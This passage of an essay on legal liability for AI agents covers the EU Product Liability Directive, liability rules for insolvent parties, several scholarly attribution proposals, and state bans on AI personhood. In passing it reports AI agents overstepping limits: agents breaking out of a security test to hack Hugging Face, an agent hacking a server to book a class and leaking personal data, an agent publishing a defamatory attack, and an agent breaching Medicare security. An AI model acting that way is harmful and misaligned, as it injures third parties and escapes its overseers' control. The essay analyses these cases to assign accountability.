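The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release.

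Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the law makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

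Some of the provisions concern reprogramming. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product's release, but not if the defect came from software under its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer could therefore be liable for not retraining a model. A firm also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies another maker's product outside that maker's control and then puts it on the market. Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards might qualify as a substantial modification.

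The release of a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. This rule is sensible, because otherwise companies would have a reason to delay repairs. It also lets a company fix a fault without admitting to one, whereas Maimonides held that repentance requires confession. The fix doesn't cancel the claim of anyone the old version injured.

The directive would help few of the victims in these cases. It compensates only human beings, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. The organisations whose systems the Claude models entered couldn't claim under it, and neither could Shambaugh for the harm to his reputation. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, and this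 exclusion might protect Steinberger.

Manufacturers also have a defence that suits AI developers well. They aren't liable if they prove that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence, within limits. Where it remains, a developer might use it if its model behaved well on every known test, but couldn't if it had left one out.

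In 2022, the European Commission had also proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission approved the proposal's withdrawal in July 2025, as its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) records. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that the Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree. The victim of a defamatory article must therefore rely on existing national law.

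### When somebody can't pay

Suppose an AI system causes a $100,000 loss to a victim who did nothing wrong. A court finds the developer 50% at fault, the operator 30% and the user 20%, but the operator is insolvent and pays nothing.

Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. The victim collects $50,000 from the developer and $20,000 from the user, and loses the remaining $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $100,000 from any party at fault, and whoever pays can then seek contributions from the others. Legal systems differ on who then bears the missing $30,000.

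| Rule | Victim bears | Developer bears | User bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several: the developer pays, and the user contributes only its own share | $0 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several: developer and user split the missing share 5 to 2 | $0 | $71,429 | $28,571 |

The objection to joint and several liability is that it can be hard on a defendant who was only partly at fault. If the developer has also gone bankrupt, the user, who was 20% at fault, owes the whole $100,000. But under the proportionate rule, the victim would get only $20,000 and bear the other $80,000 despite not being at fault. It is better for the user, who helped cause the harm, to cover the missing share than for the victim to do so.

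Under the proportionate rule, Tesla's compensation in *Benavides* covered only its 33% share. Under the EU directive, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a third party's conduct doesn't reduce what they owe. If the loss in the example were an injury caused by the developer's defective product, the developer would owe the victim full compensation.

The economist John Quiggin favours joint and several liability in a Crooked Timber blog post about an AI agent that breached the security of Australia's Medicare system. He considers the case where nobody can work out whether the user or the developer was at fault. In the example, the court knows each party's share but one party can't pay. The rule helps the victim in both cases.

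Quiggin assumes that either the developer or the operator must have made a mistake. He doesn't discuss harm that occurs even when everyone takes reasonable care, and his rule would need a further argument to cover it. He expects liability to make companies remove some of agents' useful abilities, such as logging in with passwords, and he would welcome that. Joint and several liability would put most of the pressure on whoever has the most money, usually the developer, so a small operator with few assets might go on taking risks.

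### Tracing harm to human choices

Several proposals from 2026 would identify the people responsible without deciding anything about the machine. Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, published one in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes his five layers of human choice, which fit the Matplotlib case quite well.

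| Layer | What people choose | In Rathbun's case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | What the model companies rewarded in training |
| Training and alignment | Data, design and feedback | How the companies taught the model to handle conflict |
| Deployment | Uses, permissions and safeguards | The operator let the agent publish without approval |
| Instructions | What the user asks for | SOUL.md, and orders to reply without asking |
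| Ongoing care | Monitoring and response | The operator left the agent running for six days |

Hilbert would have a court ask at each layer whose decision was involved, whether it caused foreseeable harm that a reasonable alternative could have reduced, and how to divide the responsibility. In Rathbun's case, this quickly reveals three poor decisions by the operator but much less about the companies, because nobody outside them knows which model wrote the article or how its maker trained it.

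Hilbert recognizes that evidence is a problem, so he suggests presuming that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless it can show that it took adequate care. For harm that can't be divided among a chain of companies, he points to the American Superfund law on toxic waste, under which one polluter may have to pay for the whole clean-up. He rightly says that each step in an AI system's development involves deliberate human choices, but a deliberate choice needn't be careless, so a court may still find no one at fault.

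The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, concentrate on intention. Their white paper, which a law firm summarises on Mondaq, separates a system's status as a legal person from the attribution of its conduct. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds of their own. Gervais and Nay would let them treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a person or organisation. They suggest considering five factors:

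- how far the system went beyond what a human directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where it was in use, and how vulnerable its users were

Rathbun scores high on the first two criteria. But if a court treats the attack as intentional and attributes it to the operator, an operator who may only have been careless looks like someone who set out to ruin Shambaugh's name, and the law often punishes intentional harm more severely. It's also odd to count opacity towards intention, since being impossible to explain doesn't make a system more purposeful. Opacity would make more sense as a reason to shift the burden of proof, as Hilbert proposes.

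The same summary describes *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a family sued over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. In 2025 a Florida federal court let several claims go ahead based on the product's design and the foreseeable risk, without needing a theory of what the chatbot intended. The court had not decided whether the claims were true.

### Dogs, foxes and class bookings

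Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, propose classifying AI systems the way medieval English law classified animals. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that they would classify a system by how dangerous it is and whether anyone is responsible for it.

| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody does |
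|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| High risk | Pit bull: a program that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners are liable for AI systems classed as "Pomeranians" or "pit bulls", much as the owner of a goring ox is in Jewish law. The researchers want regulators to keep systems classed as "wolves" away from anything dangerous, and Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that record a system's owner and permissions. A tag would have helped Shambaugh identify Rathbun's operator. However, the operator tried to stay hidden and would presumably have removed it, so websites would also have to turn away agents without tags.

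The article's example of a wolf is less convincing. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI got onto the internet during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were dangerous, but their owner was known. Under the researchers' own scheme, the agents were an escaped pit bull rather than a wolf, and OpenAI could have been held liable for the damage.

A group of lawyers and technologists convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper in May 2026. The deputy chief executive of GovTech, the government's technology agency, retells the paper's main example in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* A woman tells her AI agent to book a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down, so the agent hacks into it, and other people's personal information leaks. The agent's written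 reasoning shows that it would normally have asked her first, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

Negligence is hard to prove at every step when an AI agent hacks a company's server while trying to make a booking. The company that built the model may never have heard of the hacked company, so it's unclear whether it owed that company a duty of care. It could have foreseen harm from a failed booking, but perhaps not a cyberattack. Finding the cause would require logs and training data that an ordinary victim can't get. An older Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, is of limited help. A trading program sold cryptocurrency at 250 times the market rate, and the court looked at what its programmer had in mind. That worked because the program did exactly what its code specified, but nobody had the hack in mind.

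One solution is to make certain parties pay regardless of fault. The GovTech official objects that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would then pay as much as one that didn't, and so would have no reason to test. The two would pay the same for any single accident, but testing can reduce a company's total costs by preventing accidents. If testing costs $1 million and cuts the number of accidents from ten to two, at $500,000 each, the company pays $2 million in total instead of $5 million. The objection is much stronger against a shared compensation fund to which every company contributes equally. Hilbert and Weinstock both suggest pooled insurance, so premiums would have to depend on each company's safety record to give companies a reason to test.

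### Making the machine liable

The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that an AI system could itself be guilty of a crime. A crime usually consists of a forbidden act and a mental element such as knowledge or intention. Hallevy thought that a machine could meet both requirements as criminal law defines them, and that criminal liability could be extended to machines as it had been to companies. He proposed deletion as the equivalent of execution, and a period out of use as the equivalent of prison.

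Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch made a more careful case in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They considered harms that would be crimes if a person had caused them but that no individual's fault can explain. Convicting the machine might publicly condemn what happened to the victim, and the prospect of losing a valuable system might make its owners more careful. Abbott and Sarch thought such punishment could be coherent but didn't recommend it, because they expected modest changes to the criminal law for people, together with wider civil liability, to achieve most of the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

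List mainly proposes requiring financial guarantees for some autonomous systems, so that victims could collect even when no human was at fault. In the example of the $100,000 loss, a guarantee of $30,000 for the operator's share would let the victim recover the full loss under either rule. The guarantee would do this whether or not the machine is a legal person. Most countries already require drivers to carry insurance, even though cars are not legal persons.

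Legal personhood could also make victims worse off. Suppose a company registers its AI agent as a person and gives it $10,000. If the agent causes a loss of $100,000 and the company's liability is limited to that deposit, the victim is left with $90,000 of the loss. Companies already use subsidiaries in this way. Courts sometimes hold the parent company liable, but that takes an expensive lawsuit. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most autonomous robots. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because they feared that manufacturers would use it to avoid responsibility.

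Punishing the machine raises other problems, even if punishment doesn't require suffering. Deleting one copy of an agent doesn't change any other copies. The owners would notice the loss, but a court that wants to deter them can fine them directly.

Weinstock's "wolves", AI agents that can't be traced to anyone, are the best candidates for machine liability because there is nobody else to sue. He suggests treating them somewhat like corporations. But a court can collect from such an agent only if it finds the agent's money, and it may be able to take that money without treating the agent as a legal person. American prosecutors already bring cases in which the named defendant is a ship or a sum of cash, though nobody thinks the cash did anything wrong.

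### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. Idaho's 2022 law denies it to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but leaves existing companies and cities as legal persons (*Idaho Legislation*). North Dakota followed in 2023. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any government body in the state to recognise personhood in AI, land, plants or the weather, among other things. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes (FastDemocracy).

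Oklahoma's House passed a bill of this kind by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. It seems to have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules. The bill's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", which is again the worry about responsibility laundering.

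Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, criticises these laws in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but objects that the laws close the question permanently, with no expiry date or scientific review. He proposes that they lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review.

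Rost's criticism applies better to the Ohio and Missouri bills, which make factual claims that could be wrong, than to the Idaho and Utah laws. Ohio's bill would declare that no AI system has consciousness or self-awareness, and Missouri's would declare AI systems "non-sentient". Idaho and Utah decided only who counts as a legal person, which has never depended on consciousness, as Idaho's exception for companies shows. A later legislature can also repeal any of these laws, though an expiry date would force it to reconsider the question.

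The bans make less difference to victims than their sponsors suggest. They prevent a court from holding an AI system liable, but they don't make anyone else liable. Someone in Idaho defamed by an agent like Rathbun would still have to identify a person or company and prove a case against them.
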